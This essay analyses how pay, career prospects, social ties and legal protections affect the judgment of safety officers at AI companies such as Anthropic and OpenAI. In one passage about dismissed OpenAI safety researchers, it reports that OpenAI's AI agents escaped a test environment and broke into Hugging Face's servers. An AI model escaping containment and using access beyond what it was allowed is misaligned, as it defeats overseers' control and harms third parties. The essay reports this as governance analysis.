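The richest companies may now be able to afford to pay even their entire staff in cash. Anthropic's staff costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023, but only 15% of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to DoNews. At the third quarter's rate, replacing all staff equity with cash would cost about $4.4 billion a year. Mowshowitz put the company's positive cash flow at $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

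Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but much of that loss may not have reduced the cash it had available to pay staff. Mowshowitz attributed the first half's loss of about $80 billion to accounting rules. Anthropic had issued notes whose value rose with its stock, and it had to record the rise as a loss although it paid out no money.

OpenAI would have found it harder to pay only in cash. Its stock pay came to 46.2% of revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. A young company with little revenue has a good reason to pay in shares, so a rule against all staff equity would hurt new AI companies much more than established ones.

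These sums also overstate what stockholders would lose. When a company gives an employee $1.5 million of new shares, its existing stockholders own a smaller part of the company. If it instead sold those shares to an investor for $1.5 million and paid the employee with the proceeds, the existing stockholders would own the same fraction as if the employee had received the shares. When OpenAI bought back staff shares, it in effect paid cash for past work, but only after the staff had spent years with a stake in its decisions.

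Buying out existing holdings would take more cash than future pay. Thirty officers with Anthropic's average holding of $43.9 million would have $1.3 billion of equity in total at the offer price. They could sell vested shares to other investors as the lock-up allowed, so the company would have to pay only for the unvested part. If half the equity were unvested, the company would make a one-time payment of about $660 million. Anthropic had about 200 times that amount on hand in October, and it would no longer have to deliver the unvested shares.

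Paying founders only in cash would still leave them with the shares they already own. Dario Amodei earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*), and Anthropic could easily pay that in cash. But each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion at the listing (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*), so a 5% fall would cost Amodei about 55 times his 2025 pay. Buying out both Amodei and Kaplan would take nearly $40 billion, about half of what the record offering raised.

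### Shares that rise after the grant

Cash that matches the value of a stock grant on the day it is made may not match it later. Suppose that in October 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, it gave an engineer $1 million of stock and a safety officer $1 million in cash. By March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion. If the engineer's stock rose in proportion, it would have been worth about $1.7 million.

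That is slightly too generous to the engineer, because OpenAI had issued new shares. The $852 billion included $122 billion that investors had just put in, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The old shares were therefore worth $730 billion. If OpenAI issued no others in the meantime, the engineer had:

$1 million × 730/500 = $1.46 million

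The officer had fallen $460,000 behind in about five months. At Anthropic the gap would have been much larger, because its valuation roughly quadrupled during 2026.

An economist might deny that the officer had lost anything. On the day of the grant, the officer could have had either the stock or cash of equal value, and the stock could have fallen. Anthropic stock bought for $1 million at the first trade on 19 November was worth about $735,000 four trading days later. Most people with a mortgage and one employer should prefer $1 million in cash to $1 million in one company's stock that they cannot sell for years.

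Many AI staff don't see cash as a full substitute for stock of equal value. Investors reportedly offered to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock from Anthropic's employees early in 2026, but the employees sold less than that, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). One possible reason is that some expected a better price after the listing. If so, they were right to turn down cash of equal value. Others did sell, and by June staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion between them, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

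Topping up the officer's cash whenever the stock rises would recreate the financial stake that cash-only pay is meant to remove. If the company had promised to match the engineer's gains, the officer would have received an extra $460,000 in March. A delay that then took 5% off the share price would have cost the officer and the engineer $73,000 each.

A company could instead pay officers a premium for giving up the chance that their equity would grow. Because the company would fix the premium in advance, the officers would have no stake in the share price. If it paid each of the 30 officers 50% more than the value of the equity they gave up, the annual bill would rise from $45 million to $67.5 million. That premium would have more than covered OpenAI's growth in those five months, but not Anthropic's in 2026.

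The officer could also invest the cash in a broad index fund and share in some of the wider economy's growth. Some officers would still end up much poorer than colleagues who kept their stock. No fixed payment can rule this out, because the officer has to give up any share in the company's growth, which has no upper limit.

### Who would refuse and who would apply

Cash equal to an equity grant's current value would appeal most to people who expect less from the company's stock, and some of them will expect less because they think AI is dangerous. A researcher who expects Anthropic's shares to double would want about $2 million in cash to replace a $1 million grant, while one who thinks governments may soon halt frontier AI development would happily take $1 million.

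This could make a cash-paid safety team too ready to raise the alarm. But equity selects in the other direction. Shares appeal more to people who think a company's products will soon be worth trillions, and probably less to people who think those products may kill everyone. Switching from equity to cash would reverse the selection rather than remove it. A company could compensate by hiring people with different forecasts and checking their judgments of past results against what is now known.

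A company that paid only cash would be much more likely to lose its best test-builders than its best weapons experts. A machine learning engineer who can build difficult tests of a model's abilities has probably had offers of stock from several AI companies. A biologist at a university or a government laboratory may never have been offered equity, and a cash salary of $2 million would be many times their current pay.

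A company could protect recruitment by letting the engineers who build the tests keep their equity and paying cash only to the people who interpret the results. But the cash-paid officer would then depend on tests that people with equity had chosen, as an outside trustee does.

A cash salary of $2 million could also attract some applicants who care about little besides money, though evidence from government hiring suggests that this risk is easy to exaggerate. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a recruitment drive for government jobs in Mexico that offered either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month, with the salary assigned at random to each recruitment site. The higher salary attracted applicants who did better on intelligence tests and were no less motivated by public service. These were development jobs in poor towns, so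 the result may not apply to people choosing between several multimillion-dollar offers, but it suggests that cutting safety pay would be a poor way to find people who care about the work.

Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people motivated by the work rather than the money, according to Fore. That makes equity harder to defend, because if safety staff care too little about money for equity to affect their judgment, few should leave when the company offers them the same value in cash. Many departures would mean that they care about the stock quite a lot.

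The two claims can both be true. A person might choose the better-paid of two similar jobs and still never distort a test result for money, or might want stock mainly to give it away. But a company that expects to lose half its safety team if it replaces their stock with cash of equal value has reason to worry that the stock could affect the team's judgment.

### Pay at evaluators and public institutes

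The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has recruited skilled people without offering equity. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. More than half of the top figure was a special allowance, because ordinary civil service pay was too low to compete. But £145,000 was about a seventh of the average cost of an Anthropic employee in 2026.

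The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. METR pays better and has also attracted people from AI companies. In 2025 it advertised research salaries of roughly $250,000 to more than $400,000. If researchers this experienced will work for a fraction of company pay and no stock, a company that replaces stock with its full value in cash should be able to find 30 competent safety officers.

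There are two reasons for caution. People who come from AI companies may have made enough from their old equity to afford a pay cut that a 26-year-old with student loans could not. A public institute also offers things a company can't, such as influence over government policy and the chance to test several companies' models, and some of its recruits would refuse to work for an AI company on any terms.

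People also leave for the AI companies. Tomek Korbak, who studied how to control untrustworthy AI systems, moved from Anthropic to the UK institute and then to OpenAI. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic from a grant-maker that could not offer stock.

Neither move shows that equity was the attraction. The money was a factor in Carlsmith's decision to keep his equity, but he went mainly because he thought he might do the most good there. He also wanted to see firsthand how a frontier company works. Researchers outside the companies have less computing power and usually see new models later, if at all.

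A safety officer paid in cash instead of equity of the same value would still have access to the company's computers and unreleased models, and would still work with the people who build those models. The staff losses at outside bodies are therefore a better argument against moving all safety work outside the companies than against paying cash inside them. They are also a good argument against lower pay. A public institute can partly make up for lower pay with its public mission, but an AI company that paid its safety staff less than its other employees would have little to offer them in return.

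### Anthropic's donation match

At Anthropic, an officer who gives up equity also loses the company's match for donated stock. The match might matter more to some officers than their own pay. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's figures for prospective investors included a large non-cash expense, which gave some indication of the large sums charities would soon receive.

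The loss to charities depends on when the employee joined. With $1 million of equity, a relatively early employee could pledge $500,000, and the match would bring the charities' total to $2 million. A later employee with the same equity could pledge $250,000, and the charities would get $500,000 with the match. If officers on cash pay gave away the same amounts without a match, charities would receive $1.5 million less in the first case and $250,000 less in the second.

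Anthropic could solve this by matching cash donations at the same rate. On the later employees' terms, matching the donations of 30 officers paid $1.5 million each would cost at most $11.25 million a year. On the early employees' terms, it could cost up to $67.5 million, more than the officers' replacement pay of $45 million. Either way, the match would be a fixed dollar amount, so a higher share price would no longer make the officers' gifts worth more to their favourite charities.

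An officer who legally promised half of their shares to charity before taking the job can't return those shares to the company. Anthropic could let the officer transfer them to the charities immediately and pay the match it had promised. If it cancelled the match instead, the employees who had pledged the most would have the strongest reason to refuse the safety job.

Officers who planned to donate their shares would still lose a tax advantage, because donating shares that have risen in value usually avoids the capital gains tax due on a sale. For an officer who meant to keep the money, selling mostly brings forward a tax bill that would have come anyway, so the company could lend the officer the money for the tax instead of paying it outright.

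### Moving between jobs

Researchers at AI companies often change teams. One participant in the 2024 discussion expected that separate terms for evaluators would make it much harder to move into or out of the job.

An engineer who spends one year judging whether new models could help build biological weapons would have to sell vested shares and exchange unvested ones for cash, and might then wait another year before receiving equity again. If the engineer started with $2 million of stock and the share price rose by 50% over those two years, they would miss a $1 million gain. Few people would give up the chance of such a gain for a job they meant to do for only a year.

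With cash-only pay, the company could lose expertise as well as a few volunteers. Someone who trained the last model knows where its successor is likely to behave strangely. If only career evaluators judge new models, they may slowly lose touch with how the company builds them. Engineers could advise the evaluators without taking part in the decision. The company could also appoint safety officers for three or four years, so that each of them had to rearrange their finances only once.

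Unvested equity also keeps people in their jobs, but deferred cash can do the same. A company could promise an officer $6 million in four yearly payments of $1.5 million, and the officer would forfeit any remaining payments by resigning. The officer would have no stake in the share price. However, the company should not be able to cancel the payments by dismissing the officer.

Cash-only pay could also lower an officer's standing. According to Fore, at least 400 early Anthropic employees hold stock worth $100 million or more. A new officer paid $2 million a year would take 50 years to earn $100 million before tax. But most of that gap comes from joining late, so a new engineer with ordinary equity would face most of it too.

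### Who counts as a decision-maker

The cost depends mainly on how many people the rule covers. At OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in equity per employee, replacing equity with cash would cost $15 million a year for ten people and $150 million for 100. If Anthropic included all of the 200 or more employees who see its full risk reports, it would pay at least $300 million a year at that rate.

Most of those readers don't decide anything. A better criterion is whether a different judgment by the person could plausibly have changed the verdict. The signatories meet it, as do the lead author of each risk assessment and the person who decides when to stop testing. A software engineer who keeps the test computers running usually doesn't, unless they also choose which failed runs to discard.

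In the 2024 discussion, the reader who had estimated the $600 million pointed out that a company would have to state who is responsible for evaluations, who decides whether to go ahead, and how much those people may rely on other employees. The participant who expected trouble with job moves replied that companies ought to define this anyway, and that the answer was probably obvious. It is obvious for the signatories but much less so for employees below them, because a researcher with no formal role may persuade an evaluator over lunch that a bad result was a fluke.

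Some staff would also try to stay off the list. If joining it means giving up stock, a senior researcher may prefer to be called an adviser, while a junior colleague on cash pay signs the assessment and follows the adviser's view. The company could discourage this by naming the people on the list before each round of tests and recording who changes a draft conclusion afterwards. If the same adviser's view keeps prevailing, the company should add that adviser to the list or have someone without equity examine the evidence before the adviser comments on it.

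## Whether career, reputation and friendships bring the conflict back

Suppose an AI company appoints a safety officer who earns $2 million a year in cash and has no stake in any AI company, even through a spouse. The officer still wants to keep the job, find a good one afterwards, have the respect of other researchers and get on with colleagues. Holding back a model could put any of these at risk. Approving a model that later causes harm could too, so these concerns do not always favour release.

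### How career concerns work

Bengt Holmström, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, set out the standard model of career concerns in 1982. He imagined a manager whose ability nobody knows for certain, including the manager. Employers see the results of the manager's work but not the effort behind them, and luck also plays a part:

result = ability + effort + luck

After each result, employers revise their estimate of the manager's ability:

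new estimate = old estimate + weight × (result − expected effort − old estimate)

The weight is between 0 and 1. It is larger when employers know little about the manager and smaller when results depend heavily on luck. Suppose employers estimate the manager's ability at 10 and expect an effort of 5, so they expect a result of 15. If the result is 19 and the weight is one half, they raise their estimate by half of the extra 4, to 12, and will pay the manager more next year.

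The manager can therefore earn more later by working harder now. Employers expect the extra effort, so it doesn't fool them, but without it the manager would seem to have low ability. The incentive fades as the manager's record grows, because each new result changes employers' estimate of that ability less. So a safety officer near the end of a long career should worry less about reputation than one with two years' experience.

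Holmström also showed that career concerns can lead managers to choose the wrong projects for the firm. A project that reveals how good a manager's judgment is puts their future pay at risk, so they may turn down one that would benefit the firm and choose one that will look good to people who see only the results.

A safety officer has the same problem when deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Executives and future employers see what happens afterward, but they seldom see how carefully the officer read the evidence.

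| | What others see if the officer approves | What others see if the officer delays |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | Possibly a disaster, perhaps years later | A delay and no disaster |
| Harmless model | A release on time and no disaster | A delay and no disaster |

Nobody can tell a wise delay from a needless one by looking at the outcome. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime and nothing goes wrong, even a wise delay may look foolish.

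Suppose any delay would cost the officer $100,000 in future pay, while a disaster would cost them $5 million if investigators traced it to their approval. If the model is dangerous, there is a one-in-five chance that this happens during the officer's career. Approving it then has an expected cost of:

chance that the model is dangerous × 1/5 × $5 million

This equals $100,000 when the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so an officer who cared only about their career would approve a model with a 9% chance. If every dangerous model caused a disaster that investigators traced to the officer, the officer would delay any model with more than a 2% chance. Better accident investigation could therefore make officers more careful without changing their pay, though it wouldn't help with a catastrophe that left nobody alive to investigate it.

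Critics of drug regulators have long complained that officials have a career reason to delay approvals. When a new drug kills people, Congress may question the officials who approved it, but few people ever learn who died waiting for a good drug. At an AI company, every delay hurts the executives, so a safety officer who reports to them has more reason to approve.

Career concerns also give people a reason to agree with their colleagues. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that managers may copy each other to protect their reputations, because a mistake that everyone made reveals little about any one person's ability. This is another weakness of Anthropic's two signatures, because an RSO who refuses alone and turns out to be wrong looks worse than one who was wrong together with the chief executive.

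### Salary and dismissal

An officer with a large cash salary has a reason not to annoy the people who can dismiss them. An officer who lost a $2 million post and found another at METR for $400,000 would earn $1.6 million a year less. If refusing to approve a model raised the chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, and the officer would otherwise have stayed for three years, the expected loss would be $480,000. The evaluator with $3 million of equity would lose $150,000, less than a third as much, if its value fell by 5%.

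An officer paid only in cash still has a financial reason to do what superiors want, because losing the job means losing the salary. An officer with equity has the same conflict and could lose unvested shares as well, but the high salary that makes up for missing equity keeps the conflict large. Superiors usually want release, though executives worried about lawsuits or regulators may want caution.

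OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026, made this fear concrete. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had disclosed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

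Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but would not put that in writing. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns to the press about whether OpenAI could monitor its newest model.

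OpenAI gave a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the public statement in which the company called the investigation thorough.

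The public evidence does not show which account is right, and each could be partly right. OpenAI may have found real breaches and punished them more harshly because these employees had been inconvenient. The effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. The three wrote in their letter that current employees were afraid to speak up.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed two researchers, one of them Leopold Aschenbrenner of its safety staff. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers. He also said the company had told him he was fired rather than warned because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. Safety researchers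 handle a lot of secret information and often need to discuss their work with outsiders, so a company that wants to get rid of one may easily find a breach of confidentiality.

A company can also weaken an officer without dismissing anyone. The Next Web counted several safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved since 2024, including one that lasted 16 months and whose leader became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team, telling The Next Web for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that strong research leaders in each risk area now reported to Saachi Jain. Whether or not the team was disbanded, someone who used to work for a separate head of preparedness may now have a different boss.

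### The next job

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an officer who falls out with one may have few others to turn to. *Motivation Under Monopsony* (Stratton, 2026) models workers who rarely receive outside offers. They get a small rise for unexpectedly good work, but unexpectedly bad work leads to a large pay cut or the end of the job. They therefore aim for acceptable results and avoid projects that could go badly wrong for them.

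A safety officer often takes the least personal risk by following precedent or asking for a committee's opinion. But Stratton's model is theoretical, and in 2026 many experienced AI researchers have plenty of job offers. The model probably fits a biologist who has spent six years on one company's weapons tests better than an engineer whom every AI company would like to hire.

Studies of the revolving door, the movement of staff between checkers and the companies they check, have found bias in both directions. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied credit rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated, comparing each analyst's ratings with another agency's ratings of the same company. Before changing jobs, the analysts had rated their future employers too favourably, but the researchers found no sign that they had done the same for other companies. A generally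 lenient analyst would have favoured the other companies too, so the prospect of a particular job is the likelier explanation.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) found nearly the opposite among lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Those who later joined private law firms had, on average, obtained tougher outcomes, as measured by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the case named the chief executive. Lawyers trying to please future employers should have been gentler. However, lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

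The two results are consistent because the employers wanted different things. A company with a credit rating wants a better rating. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants a lawyer who knows how to win SEC cases, and a good way for an SEC lawyer to show this is to win cases against the kind of companies the firm defends. Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that even among rating analysts, investment banks were more likely to hire those whose ratings had been accurate.

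A safety officer who hopes to run a research team at the same company next year is like the rating analysts, because the future employer gains from a favourable verdict. One who hopes to work for METR or the UK AI Security Institute is more like the SEC lawyers. The prospect of a job at a rival could bias the officer in either direction. The rival may want someone with a reputation for rigour, and would also profit from the delay.

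A safety officer has few likely employers, and they know each other. An officer who is unsure where they will want to work in five years has a reason to avoid offending any of these employers, even without a job offer.

### Professional standing

Few things could damage a safety officer's reputation among safety researchers more than approving a model that later caused deaths. Being known for giving in to pressure would probably hurt it too. Officers who care what these researchers think therefore have a reason to be cautious, and sometimes to be more cautious than the evidence justifies.

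A public quarrel with an employer need not end a career. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he joined Anthropic to lead similar work. But Leike was already one of the best-known researchers in the field, and a junior evaluator who made the same complaint might not find another job so quickly.

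The effect of professional standing depends on whose respect the safety officer wants. Some researchers may admire boldness more than caution. If an officer delays three models that turn out to be harmless, colleagues may stop taking the officer's warnings seriously. Engineers who build models and campaigners who want to stop them also have different ideas of good judgment.

Publishing the officer's reasoning could make this concern more useful, because other experts could judge the decision itself and rely less on whether the release went well. Publishing only the verdict could make things worse. The economist Andrea Prat showed in 2005 that when observers see what experts decide but not the consequences, the experts may ignore their own evidence and do what a competent person would be expected to do. The officer might likewise approve a model from a respected team simply because such models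 are usually safe.

### Friends, colleagues and spouses

Loyalty to colleagues who own a lot of company stock usually favours release. If a safety officer's decision lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, ten colleagues with average holdings would together lose about $22 million. But loyalty could favour delay if the officer's close friends are safety researchers who worry about the model.

The best-known personal tie at a frontier company is the marriage of Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and left in 2024. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) that he no longer worked much on grants, and that he thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. A reader then guessed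 that he might be among the ten people who would lose most from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would try to sell the Anthropic equity.

Karnofsky replied that the equity was his wife's and the decision was hers. He said that selling or donating all of it could also affect how Anthropic was governed, because the shares carried important voting rights. Doing so would make little difference to his real or perceived conflict of interest, he argued, since he could not claim to be impartial about a company whose president was his wife, "equity or no". He added that his new job gave him no authority over grants, and that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He expected most of what he advocated to lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect.

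He was right that selling would not make him independent, because his wife would still have her salary, her friends and much of her life's work at Anthropic. But even if a spouse's career biases people a great deal, selling could still achieve a lot, since a 5% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost the household nearly $1 billion. The voting rights are a better objection to selling, though a company could in principle separate votes from money, as Anthropic has done with its Class E stock.

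The question became more practical in January 2025, when Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff, where he has worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy. At Carnegie he could only make arguments, which readers were free to discount, but someone who helps write a company's safety policy can affect where its thresholds lie. Anthropic would not let him review its risk reports from outside, because his wife works there and both have a financial interest. His own explanation suggests that if selling the shares would not remove a person's conflict, that person can give advice but should leave decisions about thresholds to someone else.

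When Karnofsky joined Carnegie in 2024, its president was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became an Anthropic trustee. By late 2026 both men were on Anthropic's staff. Nothing suggests that either acted improperly. But a company that wanted a safety officer with no such ties would have to search well outside the people who have spent years thinking about AI risk.

### Whether surroundings matter more than equity

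The Anthropic employee who saw friends and colleagues as much stronger sources of bias than equity guessed that even a choice such as whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times as much effect as stock on how someone thinks about these questions. On this view, critics of equity are working on a small problem when much larger ones are easier to fix.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In a study by Moore and colleagues, agents on a fixed fee still gave valuations that favoured their own side, so a role can bias people even when they aren't paid for a particular answer. But the employee's figure of ten is only a guess, and nobody has compared the two effects in the same AI evaluators.

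Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from the same claim, arguing that if colleagues bias people more than equity does, people should refuse the equity and also plan explicitly how to resist what everyone around them believes. The participant said this applied to AI pessimists too. Scholl agreed that people should try to avoid both kinds of bias.

This reply is convincing because a company can remove the equity with a contract, while nobody can write a contract that gives a safety officer new friends. Equity may also be harder to correct for in a group. Suppose that social surroundings push each evaluator's estimate of a model's danger up or down by about ten percentage points, depending on whom they know, while equity lowers everyone's estimate by two points. In the average of 25 evaluators with unrelated social lives, the ups and downs would mostly cancel and leave a typical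 error of:

10 / √25 = 2 percentage points

Equity would still lower the average by two points, so it would matter just as much in the group despite being one-fifth as large in each person. But evaluators who all work at Anthropic have overlapping social lives, so much of their shared bias would remain. To get the benefit of averaging, the company would need some evaluators from universities, public bodies and other places where people disagree about AI.

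### Sam Altman without equity

Sam Altman's career at OpenAI shows that someone who gives up direct equity can still have other interests in the company. In June 2023 he said that he had no stake apart from an "immaterial" interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator (Fortune, 2023). The following year, Altman and OpenAI's finance chief told staff that investors were concerned about his lack of equity, and the board discussed giving him some (Fortune, 2024).

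Sam Altman still had no direct equity in OpenAI in October 2026, according to *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). He told Vanity Fair that he kept a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator.

But he had much larger interests in OpenAI's business partners. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) described a document that lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, showed in court that May. It listed Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, including $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build fusion power plants. Releasing a model six weeks late would probably have little effect on Helion's value, but a long halt in AI development could have a far larger one, because AI companies are among the likeliest buyers of its electricity. If a halt cut the value of $2 billion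 of holdings by 5%, Altman would lose $100 million. By the definition used here, he was not financially disinterested in a decision about such a halt.

Altman also had a financial tie to a colleague that a ban on OpenAI stock would not have covered. According to *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman*, emails read at the trial described Altman giving part of his family office, the firm that manages his personal wealth, to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. Musk's adviser had warned that Brockman might feel "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." A rule for safety officers should therefore cover gifts and investments from colleagues.

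Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave evidence that bears more directly on safety decisions. She testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She did not think he had been telling the truth. If she was right, a chief executive without direct equity tried to get a model past a safety check. This is one witness's account. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it ruled on Musk's claims, not on this conversation.

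Altman now regrets turning down the stock because he thinks it destroyed trust. People do not expect someone to run a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars without wanting a share of it, so they looked for another motive. Dina reported that when his interviewer asked whether he did it for power, Altman said this "would be closer to true".

A safety officer on cash pay should face less of this suspicion, because a $2 million salary is an easily understood reason to do the job and a rule covering every officer would not look like a personal gesture. Power would also affect the officer differently from a chief executive, who gains it as the company grows. A safety officer's power comes mainly from being able to refuse, so an officer who enjoyed it might delay too many models.

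### Protecting the officer's job

A company could first make the officer harder to dismiss. The EU's banking directive forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who supervise management. An AI company could adopt the same rule and extend it to cuts to the officer's pay, changes to their duties and the break-up of their team. At Anthropic, where the chief executive can break a tied board vote, the rule should also require the trustees' consent.

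A fixed term gives similar protection, and making it non-renewable also removes the need to please whoever decides on reappointment. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves one 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them at will. That term is far too long for a field where a model is out of date in months. Four years would let an officer survive an unpopular decision, though finding the next job would start to matter more in the final year.

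The company could also promise severance when it hires the officer. In the earlier example, losing the job would cost the officer $1.6 million a year for three years, so a payment of $4.8 million would cover the loss. The company should owe this whether the officer was strict or lenient, and should not demand a promise of silence in return, as OpenAI used to do with departing employees.

The severance terms are hardest to write for misconduct. No company would agree to pay $4.8 million to an officer who had sold its secrets. But OpenAI gave misconduct as its reason for the October dismissals, and the three researchers would have received nothing under a severance clause that let the company decide what counted as misconduct. An outside arbitrator would have to decide, and the company would have to keep paying the officer until the ruling.

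A company could reduce the influence of officers' future job prospects by paying them for a year after their term on condition that they take no job at an AI company. With 30 officers on four-year terms, seven or eight would leave each year, and paying them would cost about $15 million a year. They could still work for universities, governments and non-profit evaluators, which have more reason to value strictness. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A company there might have to keep officers on its staff for the year, and could not easily stop them from resigning early. Some of the best candidates would also refuse to spend a year away from the newest models.

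When an analyst leaves a credit rating agency to work for a company they helped to rate in the previous year, US law requires the agency to check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating, and to revise it if necessary. An AI company could similarly have an outsider re-examine a safety officer's borderline decisions whenever the officer moves to a research or product job in the industry. The review would come too late to stop a release, but officers would know in advance that taking such a job would trigger it.

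A public body could instead lend an officer to the company. The UK AI Security Institute might send one of its scientists to OpenAI for two years, keep paying their salary and guarantee them a job when they return. OpenAI could complain about the scientist but not dismiss them. The scientist also wouldn't depend on the company for access or fees, as outside evaluators do. But if the institute paid £145,000 and OpenAI could offer ten times as much, the scientist might start to think like the rating analysts, so a waiting period would be important here too.

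Secondees would also make friends at the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full-time at nuclear plants and normally moves them within seven years, partly to keep them objective. AI companies change so fast that two years may be a better limit, even though the officer would have to leave soon after learning how the company works.

### Whistleblower protection in California

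California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that fits a safety officer well. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting certain concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by the possibility that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.

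The rules on evidence favor employees. An employee who sues has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, if a protected report had played a part, the company could no longer justify the punishment by citing misconduct in general terms.

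Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and normally inform their directors every quarter. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI, out of seven developers, had a fully public policy on raising concerns. OpenAI's later dispute with its researchers suggests that publishing a policy is not enough to make staff trust it.

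SB 53 does not list journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom staff can report. Some employees had wanted broader rights. In a June 2024 open letter (reprinted in full by VentureBeat), current and former staff of frontier companies asked for a right to warn the public when other ways of raising a concern had failed. One argument for the narrower rule is that a researcher who publishes details of how a model helps build a weapon could cause the harm they fear.

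SB 53 protects a safety officer least when test results are ambiguous, and those are the results that make financial disinterest important. If a few novices do better than expected and the officer asks for six more weeks of tests, the officer may not have reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, because the tests are meant to establish whether there is one. An officer who loses the job for asking may then have no remedy under SB 53, but a contract with guaranteed severance would pay them without requiring proof that the model was dangerous.
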